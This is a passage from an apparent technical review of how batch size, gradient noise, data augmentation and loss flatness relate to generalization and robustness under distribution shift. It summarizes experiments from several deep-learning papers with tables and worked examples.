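The third test trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with a batch size of 32 and tuned weight decay. To save computation, Lan and colleagues used only the second penalty and omitted the full gradient from it. Average test loss generally fell, although strong penalties could do harm at higher learning rates. Training took about 2.2 times as long. Without the full gradient, the penalty is the squared length of the batch gradient, and penalizing that quantity also closed the gap in full-batch training.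 The result is further evidence that such a penalty helps, but it cannot show that it does so by estimating the effect of resampling. None of the three tests compared small batches with large ones.

### Where the bootstrap account and flatness disagree

Solutions can rank differently under the explanations, as two invented valleys show. Each valley is the average of two examples' losses and has its lowest point at w = 0.

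| | Valley A | Valley B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the two examples | 5w² and 5w² | ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)² |
| Curvature of the average loss | 10 | 1 |
| Slopes of the two examples at w = 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 and 1 |
| Lowest point if a copy of the first example replaces the second | 0 | 1 |

Valley B is better under the flatness explanation because it is flatter, but valley A is better under the bootstrap account because its minimum stays in place when the data change.

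The formula for shift-curvature, ½ × C × s², explains the disagreement. Flatness depends only on the curvature C, while gradient variance also gives information about the displacement s, at least when the displacement comes from sampling. This may be why, in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, curvature and gradient variance together predicted the train-test gap better than sharpness alone.

Lan and colleagues argue that their account also avoids the objection about rescaled weights, since rescaling a network changes its path through training. This defends the account as a whole, but the gradient variance that SGD penalizes still depends on scale. For example, suppose the network that outputs w₁ × w₂ × x is trained on two examples with x = 1 and correct answers of 0.9 and 1.1. Its gradient variance is 0.02 at weights of 1 and 1, and about 1 at weights of 10 and 0.1, although the predictions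 are identical. The sharpness values differ by the same factor of 50.

### Several altered copies in one batch

Ordinary augmentation, like a small batch, makes gradients vary from step to step. Researchers can separate the two effects by putting several altered copies of each image into the same batch. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019) call this batch augmentation in *Augment your batch*. With 64 images and 10 copies of each, a step averages 640 gradients but uses only 64 distinct images. The number of steps per epoch stays the same.

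They justified the method with a stability condition. If a solution fits every example perfectly, SGD settles there as long as the largest curvature of any single batch is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Suppose two examples have curvatures of 1 and 19. With a learning rate of 0.15, the limit is about 13.3.

- With both examples in one batch, the curvature is 10. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5, so training converges.
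- With one example per batch, the two steps multiply the distance by 0.85 and −1.85. Together they multiply it by about −1.57, so training moves away.

If both examples had a curvature of 10, training would converge either way. A small batch can therefore prevent training from converging to a minimum where the examples' curvatures differ widely, even when their average curvature would allow it. Adding new images to a batch averages out these differences. Adding altered copies of the same images should average them out less, because copies of the same image have similar gradients.

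Hoffer and colleagues measured this resemblance in a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10. After five epochs, the median correlation between the gradients of an image and its altered version was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for two images of the same class and −0.04 for images of different classes. By the end of training, the values were 0.13, 0.04 and 0. The explanation is therefore stronger for early training than for the end, when the gradients of even two versions of one image were only weakly correlated.

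The table gives some of their results, with the original learning rates and numbers of epochs. The Cutout augmentation blanks out a random square of the image.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Batch augmentation | Copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | 93.78% | 40 |
| ResNet-44 with cutout, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.43% | 40 |
| VGG with cutout, CIFAR-100 | 73.03% | 75.5% | 32 |
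| AlexNet, ImageNet | 58.25% | 62.31% | 8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.3% | 76.86% | 4 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but a run with 40 copies also computed 40 times as many gradients. A better comparison is with ordinary large-batch training that uses each image equally often. For the ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues compared batches of 64 images with 10 copies each against batches of 640 distinct images, with the second run lasting 10 times as many epochs. Both runs took the same number of steps and computed the same number of gradients. Batch augmentation was about 0.5 points more accurate, which suggests the number of distinct images in a batch matters as well as the number of gradients.

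### Which source of noise helps

*Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (Fort et al., 2021) used the same method to separate two effects of augmentation. Altering images changes the average gradient, because the network learns from crops and mirror images as well as the originals. It also adds noise to the gradient, because each step uses only one random version of each image. Using more altered copies of each image per step reduces this noise without changing the average.

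They call the number of copies the augmentation multiplicity. In one set of experiments, they fixed the number of distinct images, so the batch grew with the number of copies. In another, they fixed the batch size, so more copies meant fewer distinct images. They tuned the learning rate for each combination of copies and training length. The CIFAR-100 results come from a Wide-ResNet and the ImageNet results from a ResNet-50, both without batch normalization.

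| Data | Distinct images × copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, fixed number of images | 64 × 1 | 74.1% |
| | 64 × 16 | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100, fixed batch size | 1,024 × 1 | 72.1% |
| | 256 × 4 | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, fixed number of images | 256 × 1 | 77.9% |
| | 256 × 8 | 78.4% |
| ImageNet, fixed batch size | 4,096 × 1 | 77.3% |
| | 512 × 8 | 78.6% |

With the number of distinct images fixed, reducing the augmentation noise improved accuracy slightly, so the noise did not help and probably hurt. Augmentation still helped a great deal by changing the average gradient, since the CIFAR-100 network reached only 61.4% accuracy without it.

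Replacing distinct images with copies at a fixed batch size raised the total gradient noise, because copies of one image have similar gradients. Training loss fell more slowly, but test accuracy rose by more than one percentage point on both data sets. Fort and colleagues conclude that the benefit of noise in SGD comes from the random choice of images for each batch, not from the random alterations to those images.

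The fixed-batch experiments alone do not establish this, because they lowered augmentation noise and raised sampling noise at the same time, but another comparison by Fort and colleagues supports it. They plotted accuracy against the learning rate divided by the number of distinct images. At low values of this ratio, accuracy was nearly the same regardless of the number of copies of each image. Runs with more copies stayed stable at higher values and reached better accuracy there. For augmented data, temperature may therefore be better measured by dividing the learning rate by the number of distinct images than by the total batch size.

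The rule did not hold when training continued well beyond the best number of epochs. Runs with many copies then did worse than runs with one, so augmentation noise can limit overfitting in very long runs. The ImageNet figures come from a single run at each learning rate.

These results fit the distinction in Hanin and Sun's framework. Augmentation helps mainly by changing the average loss that training minimizes. Batch sampling does not change that average, so small batches must help in another way, such as through the penalty on gradient variance.

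### How much data an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the value of an augmentation as the number of extra real images that a network trained without augmentation would need to reach the same accuracy. They estimated this by training ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger data set in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitting curves of accuracy against the number of images, with and without augmentation.

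On test images from CINIC-10, the value of augmentation depended on its type and the size of the training set. TrivialAug, which applies a random transformation from a list of 14 along with crops and mirroring, helped as much as about 100,000 extra images when the training set had 50,000. It helped less as the training set grew, because many of its altered images do not look like real ones. Mirroring alone helped less on small sets but still had some benefit up to about 350,000 images, according to the fitted curves.

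Strong augmentation helped far more under distribution shift. Geiping and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. On these images, the stronger augmentations helped more than any number of extra images from the training distribution.

Another of their experiments removed the step-to-step randomness of augmentation by replacing each training image with a single altered version, fixed in advance. With TrivialAug, this lowered accuracy on ordinary CINIC-10 test images, but it improved accuracy on the corrupted images more than adding almost any number of unaltered training images. Gradient noise from fresh alterations cannot explain that benefit, so it must come from the content of the altered images.

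Geiping and colleagues explain that augmentation broadens the support of the training data, the range of inputs that can occur. The altered images need not match the test images exactly. In one experiment, random crops considerably improved accuracy at recognizing rotated versions of 10 base images, although no rotation can produce a cropped image.

They also measured gradient noise, using batches of 128 base images. Random augmentation lowered the noise early in training and raised it later, when networks without augmentation had already fitted their data. More noise late in training was associated with flatter minima. Showing several versions of an image in the same batch reduced the late noise and led to sharper minima. Fort and colleagues found that the same change slightly improved accuracy. The networks and training recipes differed between the two studies, but together the results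 are another case in which flatter minima do not accompany better accuracy.

### From resampling to distribution shift

None of these experiments measured OOD accuracy at different batch sizes, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how sampling works. Drawing a batch of size B is equivalent to giving the examples in it a weight of 1/B and all other training examples a weight of zero. These weights vary more when batches are small, but reweighting cannot add new examples to the training set.

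The resampling view therefore applies most directly to sampling shift, since two batches differ by chance just as the training and test sets do.

It may also apply to modest changes in the proportions of subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the training data, it will make up at least 15% of about one in every 13 batches of 20 examples, so training regularly includes steps that resemble a test set with more of the subgroup. Training would almost never include steps that resemble a large change, because the subgroup would make up half or more of only about one batch in 90 million.

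The penalty on gradient variance also does little to protect rare subgroups. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the data, and its average gradient differs from that of the rest by a vector d, this difference adds p × (1 − p) × |d|² to the variance. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the subgroup makes up half the data, 0.0475 when it makes up 5%, and about 0.001 when it makes up 0.1%. Once the network fits every example perfectly, the mix of subgroups no longer affects the penalty.

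For spurious correlations, the prediction depends on whether the training set contains counterexamples. If every square in it is red, every square in every batch is red, and the network can't learn that colour is misleading at any batch size. If 5% of the examples break the pattern, 36% of batches of 20 contain no counterexamples, and colour predicts the label perfectly in those batches. In the other batches, counterexamples have at least the 5% weight they have in the full training set. Gradients from the two kinds of batch therefore disagree, and the network can reduce the disagreement by learning shape or by memorizing the counterexamples. Only experiments with spurious correlations can show which happens more often.

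Resampling does not directly help with blurred images unless the training set already contains some blur. Augmentation can add blur, or other alterations that happen to prepare the network for it. Resampling is similarly limited for new domains, though the training set may contain useful variation. If the training set has equal numbers of slides from three hospitals, each hospital's share of a batch has a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points in batches of 20 and about 1 point in batches of 2,000. Small batches might therefore favour features that work at all three hospitals. Whether those features also work at a fourth depends on how its slides differ, which cannot be learned from the batches.

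## Perturbed inputs and spurious correlations

The case for small batches is strongest for perturbed inputs and spurious correlations. The shift-curvature argument applies only if a test minimum lies close to the training minimum, which may be true when the inputs change slightly. With a spurious correlation, any counterexamples in the training data make gradients differ across examples, and SGD penalizes those differences more strongly when batches are small. In experiments on both kinds of shift, small batches or high temperatures performed better, sometimes by a wide margin. But the widest margin comes from a weak test, and most work on spurious correlations varied the learning rate instead of the batch size.

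### Images altered to mislead a network

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, trained networks at different batch sizes and tested them on adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to cause errors. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights:

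perturbed image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network's output because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that increasing any one of them by 1 would raise or lower the output by 0.1. If all the numbers change by 0.02 in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.11. If they all change by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the output moves by about 6.1.

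The main network, C1, has two convolutional layers. Yao and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout until the training loss reached 0.001. It classified all the unaltered training images correctly at every batch size.

| Batch size | Test accuracy, unaltered | Test accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Test accuracy, ε = 0.02 | Largest eigenvalue, training loss | Largest eigenvalue, test loss |
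|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68% | 42.70% | 30.38% | 0.64 | 32.78 |
| 32 | 76.77% | 43.30% | 31.23% | 0.97 | 45.28 |
| 64 | 77.32% | 44.76% | 32.59% | 0.77 | 48.06 |
| 128 | 78.84% | 39.09% | 25.2% | 1.33 | 137.5 |
| 256 | 78.54% | 34.94% | 19.99% | 3.34 | 338.3 |
| 512 | 79.25% | 25.08% | 12.94% | 16.88 | 885.6 |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 21.57% | 8.40% | 51.67 | 2,372 |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 16.31% | 3.77% | 80.18 | 3,769 |

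Models trained with batch sizes 16 and 2,048 differ in accuracy by 0.37 points on unaltered images and by almost 27 points on images perturbed with ε = 0.02. The largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian is 125 times as large with batch size 2,048 as with 16.

Accuracy on perturbed images rises slightly up to batch size 64 before declining, and the training curvature is lower at 64 than at 32. Accuracy on unaltered images peaks at 512, but at that batch size accuracy at ε = 0.02 is less than half its best value. These results are evidence against batch sizes in the hundreds or thousands, but they give no reason to go below 64.

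Large-batch networks were just as fragile on images they had trained on. At ε = 0.02, accuracy on perturbed training images fell from 48.07% at batch size 16 to 4.14% at batch size 2,048. Sampling shift cannot explain this drop, because the original images came from the training set.

In other networks, accuracy on perturbed images also fell as batch size grew. In a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 0.02 fell from 38% at batch size 256 to 16% at 2,048, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy on perturbed images fell from 34.5% at batch size 64 to 28.4% at 256.

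Yao and colleagues trained the different batch sizes "under the same conditions", but they do not give the learning rate. If they used the same rate throughout, the temperature was 128 times lower at batch size 2,048 than at 16. In that case, the experiment cannot show whether a large batch with a well-tuned learning rate would be equally fragile. In a separate test, they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Accuracy on unaltered images was then 75.2% at batch size 8,000, about the same as without the increase, but only 10% (chance level) at 10,000 and above. They did not report accuracy on perturbed images for those runs.

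### What a one-step attack can show

Yao and colleagues point out that how flat the loss is when the weights change has no general connection to how flat it is when the pixels change, as they do in the attack. For a model with one weight and a loss of (wx − y)², the curvature is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2w² with respect to the input, so either can be large while the other is small.

Yao and colleagues found that the average gradient and curvature with respect to the test images were both less than half as large at batch size 512 as at batch size 32. Accuracy on images perturbed at ε = 0.02 was nevertheless lower at batch size 512 (12.9%) than at 32 (31.2%). They suggest that large-batch networks have less stable boundaries between classes. Sharpness in the weights rose as robustness fell, but the batch size could have caused each separately.

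The attack also takes only one step, in the direction that the gradient at the original image indicates is most harmful. Another direction may be worse further from that image, so the resulting accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against the most harmful change of the same size. An error proves that a network is fragile at that image, but a correct answer may only mean that the gradient did not lead to a harmful enough change.

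Yao and colleagues report no difference between the one-step attack and a ten-step version in their batch-size experiments. But for another of their networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 15.25% under the one-step attack and 4.46% under the ten-step attack. The 30% accuracy at batch size 16 might also drop under a stronger attack, which would narrow the gap between batch sizes.

The experiment also does not measure accuracy on blurred or foggy images. The attack computes a new perturbation for each network, whereas fog does not depend on the network, so a network could resist one and fail on the other.

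### Larger batches in adversarial training

Larger batches can improve robustness when training includes attacked images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier. They attacked each batch with ten small gradient steps, then updated the weights on the perturbed images. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They tested with a much stronger set of attacks, which used 100 or 200 steps and repeated restarts.

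| Batch size | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 only | Accuracy under attack, with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.80% | 56.71% |
| 256 | 50.74% | 57.57% |
| 512 | 51.68% | 57.75% |
| 1,024 | 50.60% | 58.41% |

With extra images, every doubling of the batch size helped. Without them, a batch size of 512 worked best, and 1,024 was no better than 128. The differences are small, but ten repeated runs of the standard settings varied by only about 0.2 points. Without extra images, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.3 to 1.5 points when the batch size rose above 128.

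This contradicts Yao and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Gowal and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1 for batch sizes up to 256 and raised it in proportion to batch size above that. The temperature therefore halves between batch sizes 128 and 256 and then stays constant. The comparison shows that a larger batch need not reduce robustness, but it does not test what happens when most of the gradient noise disappears.

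Adversarial training also directly provides the robustness that might otherwise come from small batches. Yao and colleagues found that it led to flatter solutions and, with very large batches, improved accuracy even on unaltered images. With all 50,000 training images in one batch, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 71.2%.

Gowal and colleagues give another reason to distrust weak attacks. One of their networks, trained with a different loss, was 71.08% accurate against a 20-step attack but only 60.63% accurate against the full set of attacks. That difference is several times larger than any effect of batch size in the table.

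### Learning rate and misleading features

The most relevant experiments on spurious correlations varied the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built most of their tests from well-known image datasets. Each image contained a feature that always determined the label and an easier one that usually matched the label.

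| Data set | Reliable feature | Misleading feature | Counterexamples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Colour of the digit | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 object | MNIST digit | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of corruption | 10% |

In the test data, the misleading feature no longer predicted the label, so a network that relied on it scored poorly. Barsbey and colleagues trained with a batch size of 100, a constant learning rate and no explicit regularization until the network classified every training image correctly. They raised the learning rate from one run to the next until a run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy.

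Higher learning rates led to better test accuracy on all four data sets. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% over learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25. For a ResNet-50 on Double MNIST, it ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. The effect was much smaller for a fully connected network on Colored MNIST, where accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 76.1%.

They also tested a pretrained Swin Transformer, a type of image classifier, on CelebA using AdamW. Here they measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and misleading feature the network classifies least accurately. It ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, and higher learning rates again helped.

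### How a few counterexamples come to dominate the loss

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation in four steps:

1. Early in training, the network learns the easy feature, so it classifies most images correctly and the counterexamples wrongly.
2. A high learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in both its correct and its incorrect predictions.
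3. The loss on a confident correct prediction is almost zero, but the loss on a confident error keeps growing. The counterexamples then provide most of the loss.
4. The resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the misleading feature.

The following example shows how strong the third step can be. A network classifies 40 images from two classes by colour alone, and one image is a counterexample, whose colour suggests the wrong class. For every image, the network's output for the class suggested by colour exceeds its output for the other class by m. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for each of the 39 ordinary images and ln(1 + e^m) for the counterexample. The last column compares how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each image's outputs, which drives the weight updates.

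| Confidence m | Loss per ordinary image | Loss on the counterexample | Counterexample's share of the loss | Its share of the total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.31 | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.13 | 30% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 85% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 98% | 91% |

The counterexample is 2.5% of the data in every row, but greater confidence has the same effect as giving it more weight. The calculation does not rule out that a network would memorize the counterexample instead of learning shape. Barsbey and colleagues argue that small learning rates allow such memorization because the pressure against the misleading feature is weaker.

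Their measurements fit the explanation. Across learning rates, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. On Colored MNIST, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 focused on colour at first and then shifted away from it, while one trained at 0.001 shifted much less. These results do not show that the larger share caused the higher accuracy, because the learning rate could have raised both.

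The benefit also seems to arise early. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Barsbey and colleagues started training at a learning rate of 0.1 and later reduced it to 0.001. About 1,000 steps (two epochs) at the higher rate gave almost the full benefit. Smith and colleagues likewise found that a high temperature early in training improved accuracy on ordinary test data.

### The batch-size results

Barsbey and colleagues also varied batch size, momentum and several forms of regularization in a ResNet-18. Their supplement gives the lowest and highest test accuracy for each.

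| Data set | Learning rate varied | Batch size varied | Momentum varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3–92.2% | 68.4–90.3% | 68.4–91.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3–47.5% | 26.0–46.2% | 25.9–46.4% |
| Double MNIST | 88.1–96.4% | 85.4–96.6% | 85.6–95.7% |

The batch-size scale runs from 0.01 to 0.3333, presumably 1/B, which would mean batch sizes from 100 down to 3. The supplement does not match accuracies to batch sizes, but the lowest accuracies are almost the same as the lowest when momentum varied. The momentum runs started at 0.1, which is close to plain SGD, so the lowest accuracies probably belong to the standard batch size of 100. If so, smaller batches did better by about 22 points on Colored MNIST, 20 on MNIST-CIFAR and 11 on Double MNIST.

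A smaller batch, a higher learning rate and more momentum all raise the temperature, and they had similar accuracy ranges, as the temperature argument predicts. But changes with no direct effect on temperature also had similar ranges. On Colored MNIST, accuracy reached 91.8% with focal loss, which puts more emphasis on badly classified examples, and 89.7% with a penalty on large weights. Models can evidently learn the reliable feature through several mechanisms, and a small batch may not work through the same one as a high learning rate.

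The proposed mechanism is another reason for doubt, because it depends on large steps that make the network confident early in training. A smaller batch at a low learning rate makes the steps noisier, but it may not make the network confident as quickly. At fixed weights, smaller batches spread the counterexamples less evenly across steps but don't raise their share of the loss over an epoch.

Barsbey and colleagues also measured how selectively the network's internal units responded to the correct class when the misleading feature was no longer informative. On MNIST-CIFAR, the highest selectivity score was 0.376 when they varied the learning rate and 0.262 when they varied the batch size. High learning rates therefore produced more selective units, even though the best accuracies were close.

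Batch normalization further complicates the comparison, because the averages it computes in a ResNet-18 are far noisier over three images than over 100. Some of the benefit attributed to small batches could come from that noise rather than from noise in the gradient.

### Subgroup accuracy and the optimizer

Waterbirds and CelebA are standard tests of worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, usually in front of a matching background. Experiments on these data sets often keep the batch size fixed. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) used 32 for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA in standard training. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) varied the learning rate and weight decay when tuning a method for rare subgroups, but kept the batch size and number of epochs from standard training. Barsbey and colleagues used 16 for both data sets. Comparing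 accuracies between these papers would not isolate the effect of batch size, because their training recipes differ in other ways.

The optimizer can affect worst-group accuracy even at a fixed batch size. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam on two image data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text data sets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to classify how one sentence relates to another, and words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of race, gender or religion correlate with the label. The batch size was 128 for images and 32 for text. The table gives averages and variation over four runs.

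| Data set | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94% | 73.44 ± 2.57% |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09% | 68.19 ± 2.66% |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59% | 67.21 ± 1.93% |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22% | 69.64 ± 2.18% |

The differences on images are within the variation between runs. The differences on text are much larger, but average accuracy on CivilComments also rose, from 73.0% to 83.7%, so SGD may have trained the text models poorly in general rather than specifically favouring misleading features.

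Vasudeva and colleagues attribute Adam's advantage to the size of its steps. If two features produce gradients of 1 and 0.1, SGD moves the first feature's weight ten times as far as the second's. SignSGD, a simplified version of Adam, moves both weights equally, so it can learn the weaker feature alongside the stronger one. The researchers proved that, for a simple two-layer network, gradient descent learns a straight boundary between two classes, while signSGD learns a bent one closer to the best possible boundary.

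A related experiment with 5,000 artificial examples compared full-batch training with a batch size of 50. Adam's boundary was less bent with the small batch, but still more bent than SGD's. Noise from the small batches may have weakened Adam's advantage here, because it flips the sign of a weak gradient more often than that of a strong one. The average movement then depends on the gradient's size again, as it does in SGD. This is only one experiment on artificial data, but it is a reason not to assume that small batches have the same effect under Adam as under SGD.

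### Batches from one environment at a time

The choice of examples for each batch can matter more than their number. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, studied data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Their model must recover a hidden matrix from linear measurements. One part of the matrix is the same in every environment. Another part varies but does not average to zero, so it helps prediction on the combined data but is misleading in a new environment.

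They proved that SGD can recover the stable part without the misleading part if each batch comes from a single environment and the learning rate is large enough. When each batch mixes examples from all the environments, SGD learns both parts. The proof requires the misleading part to vary a lot relative to its average, and the two parts to lie in nearly independent directions in the matrix.

This happens because repeatedly multiplying by a varying factor gives less growth than repeatedly multiplying by its average. Early in training, each step multiplies the model's small estimate of the misleading part by about 1 + η × a, where η is the learning rate and a is the strength of that part in the current environment. Suppose a is 8 in half of the environments and −6 in the rest, so its average is 1.

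| Batch | Learning rate | Multipliers, equally likely | Their product | Misleading part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 0.05 | 1.4, 0.7 | 0.98 | Shrinks |
| All environments mixed | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Grows |
| One environment | 0.01 | 1.08, 0.94 | 1.015 | Grows |
| Average of two random environments | 0.05 | 1.4, 1.05, 1.05, 0.7 | 1.08 | Grows |
| Average of two random environments | 0.1 | 1.8, 1.1, 1.1, 0.4 | 0.87 | Shrinks |

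The last two rows extend the calculation to mixed batches. Averaging two environments halves the variance of a, and doubling the learning rate offsets this. The ratio of the learning rate to the number of environments averaged therefore acts much like temperature, so small batches may have an advantage.

But the theorem does not apply to small batches as such. Each batch must contain enough measurements to represent its environment accurately, and Xu and colleagues used 8,000 per batch in their main simulations. A small random batch has a more uneven mix of environments than a large one, but it rarely comes from a single environment. With two equally common environments, only about one in 500 random batches of ten measurements would all come from the same one. If training slides came from several hospitals, a large batch from one hospital at a time would be better under this theory than a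 small batch drawn from all of them.

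## New domains, and where flatness stops predicting accuracy

Flatter networks often do not make fewer errors on images from new sources and in new styles, although they should if small batches help on new domains by finding flatter minima. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues compared sharpness with test error in several hundred networks and repeatedly found that the sharper ones made fewer errors on new domains. Zou and colleagues, who derived the sharpness-based OOD bound, later found in smaller comparisons that flatter networks made fewer errors.

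### Sharpness relative to the size of each weight

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a measure that avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection about rescaled weights. Worst-case adaptive sharpness lets each weight w move by at most ρ × |w| and records the largest rise in training loss:

adaptive sharpness = highest loss within those limits − loss at the solution

By this measure, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-weight network are equally sharp. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises both weights by 10%. In both cases, the product of the weights becomes 1.21 and the loss rises by 0.022. Under Keskar and colleagues' limit of ε × (|w| + 1), the two solutions are not equally sharp, because the added 1 lets small weights change by a large proportion.

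An average-case version replaces the worst change with random ones, again scaled in proportion to each weight. Under either version, a network can still look flat merely because it is very confident, as happened with the Lion optimizer. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also calculated both versions after dividing the network's outputs by their spread across the classes, which removes the effect of confidence.

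They applied these measures to five groups of networks, most of them trained by other researchers. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Networks | Number | What differed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, final learning rate |
| The same, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 54 | The same settings |
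| CLIP, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation |
| BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 50 | Random seed only |
| ResNet-18s and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Up to 200 of each | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation, blending of images |

The study does not list batch size among the settings it varied, so it tests whether flatness predicts accuracy but not whether small batches lead to flatness.

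The study tested the ImageNet networks on four OOD test sets. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The study also used ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but did not count it as the same kind of distribution shift, because accuracy on it closely follows accuracy on ImageNet.

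### Sharper networks with fewer errors

Andriushchenko and colleagues summarised each comparison with a rank correlation. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the sharper one has the higher test error and −1 if it has the lower, and the correlation is the average score over all pairs. If flatter networks generalise better, the correlation should be positive. A value of −0.5 means that the sharper network had the lower error in three quarters of the pairs.

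| Networks and sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, worst case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Same, adjusted for confidence | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Trained on ImageNet, average case | −0.44 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Same, adjusted for confidence | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
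| First trained on ImageNet-21k, worst case | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Same, adjusted for confidence | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, worst case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Same, adjusted for confidence | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

The worst-case rows use ρ = 0.002 and the average-case rows ρ = 0.1.

The fourth row is the exception, because average-case sharpness adjusted for confidence has the predicted sign on every test set for vision transformers trained from scratch. But the same measure gave weakly negative values for the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so it is not a general solution. Choosing a measure after seeing which one works would also provide little evidence that flatness predicts accuracy.

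The CLIP results are the most consistent. Across 12 versions of the sharpness measure and four OOD test sets, 44 of the 48 correlations between sharpness and error were negative, and the four positive ones all came from the largest random changes. All 48 correlations describe the same 72 networks, so they are not independent. On ImageNet itself, sharpness barely predicted these networks' error.

The ImageNet networks may not have fully fitted their training data, and away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness for small changes mostly reflects the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. To avoid this problem, the CIFAR-10 experiments included only networks with at most 1% training error. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, sharper vision transformers still tended to have lower error under 47 of 48 versions of the sharpness measure. The correlations for the ResNets were mixed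 in sign. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter ones had clearly lower error on ordinary test images, but this pattern disappeared when all the ResNets were compared together.

### What learning rate and pretraining can explain

A negative correlation does not show that sharpness itself is useful. In the CLIP networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate caused both the sharpness and the lower OOD error:

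1. CLIP had learned from a far larger and more varied collection of images than ImageNet, so its original features already worked on drawings and unusual photographs.
2. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes those features more, which costs accuracy on the new domains.
3. A high learning rate also leads to flatter solutions, and a low one to sharper solutions.

The flattest networks would then be those that had lost most of CLIP's pretrained features. Consistent with this, networks fine-tuned at higher learning rates had both lower sharpness and higher OOD error. A network trained from random weights has no good features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves its accuracy. Flatness can therefore accompany better accuracy in training from scratch and worse accuracy in fine-tuning, without having much effect in either.

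Pretraining can also improve accuracy without making a solution flatter. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalized better than those trained on ImageNet alone, but their worst-case sharpness was considerably higher.

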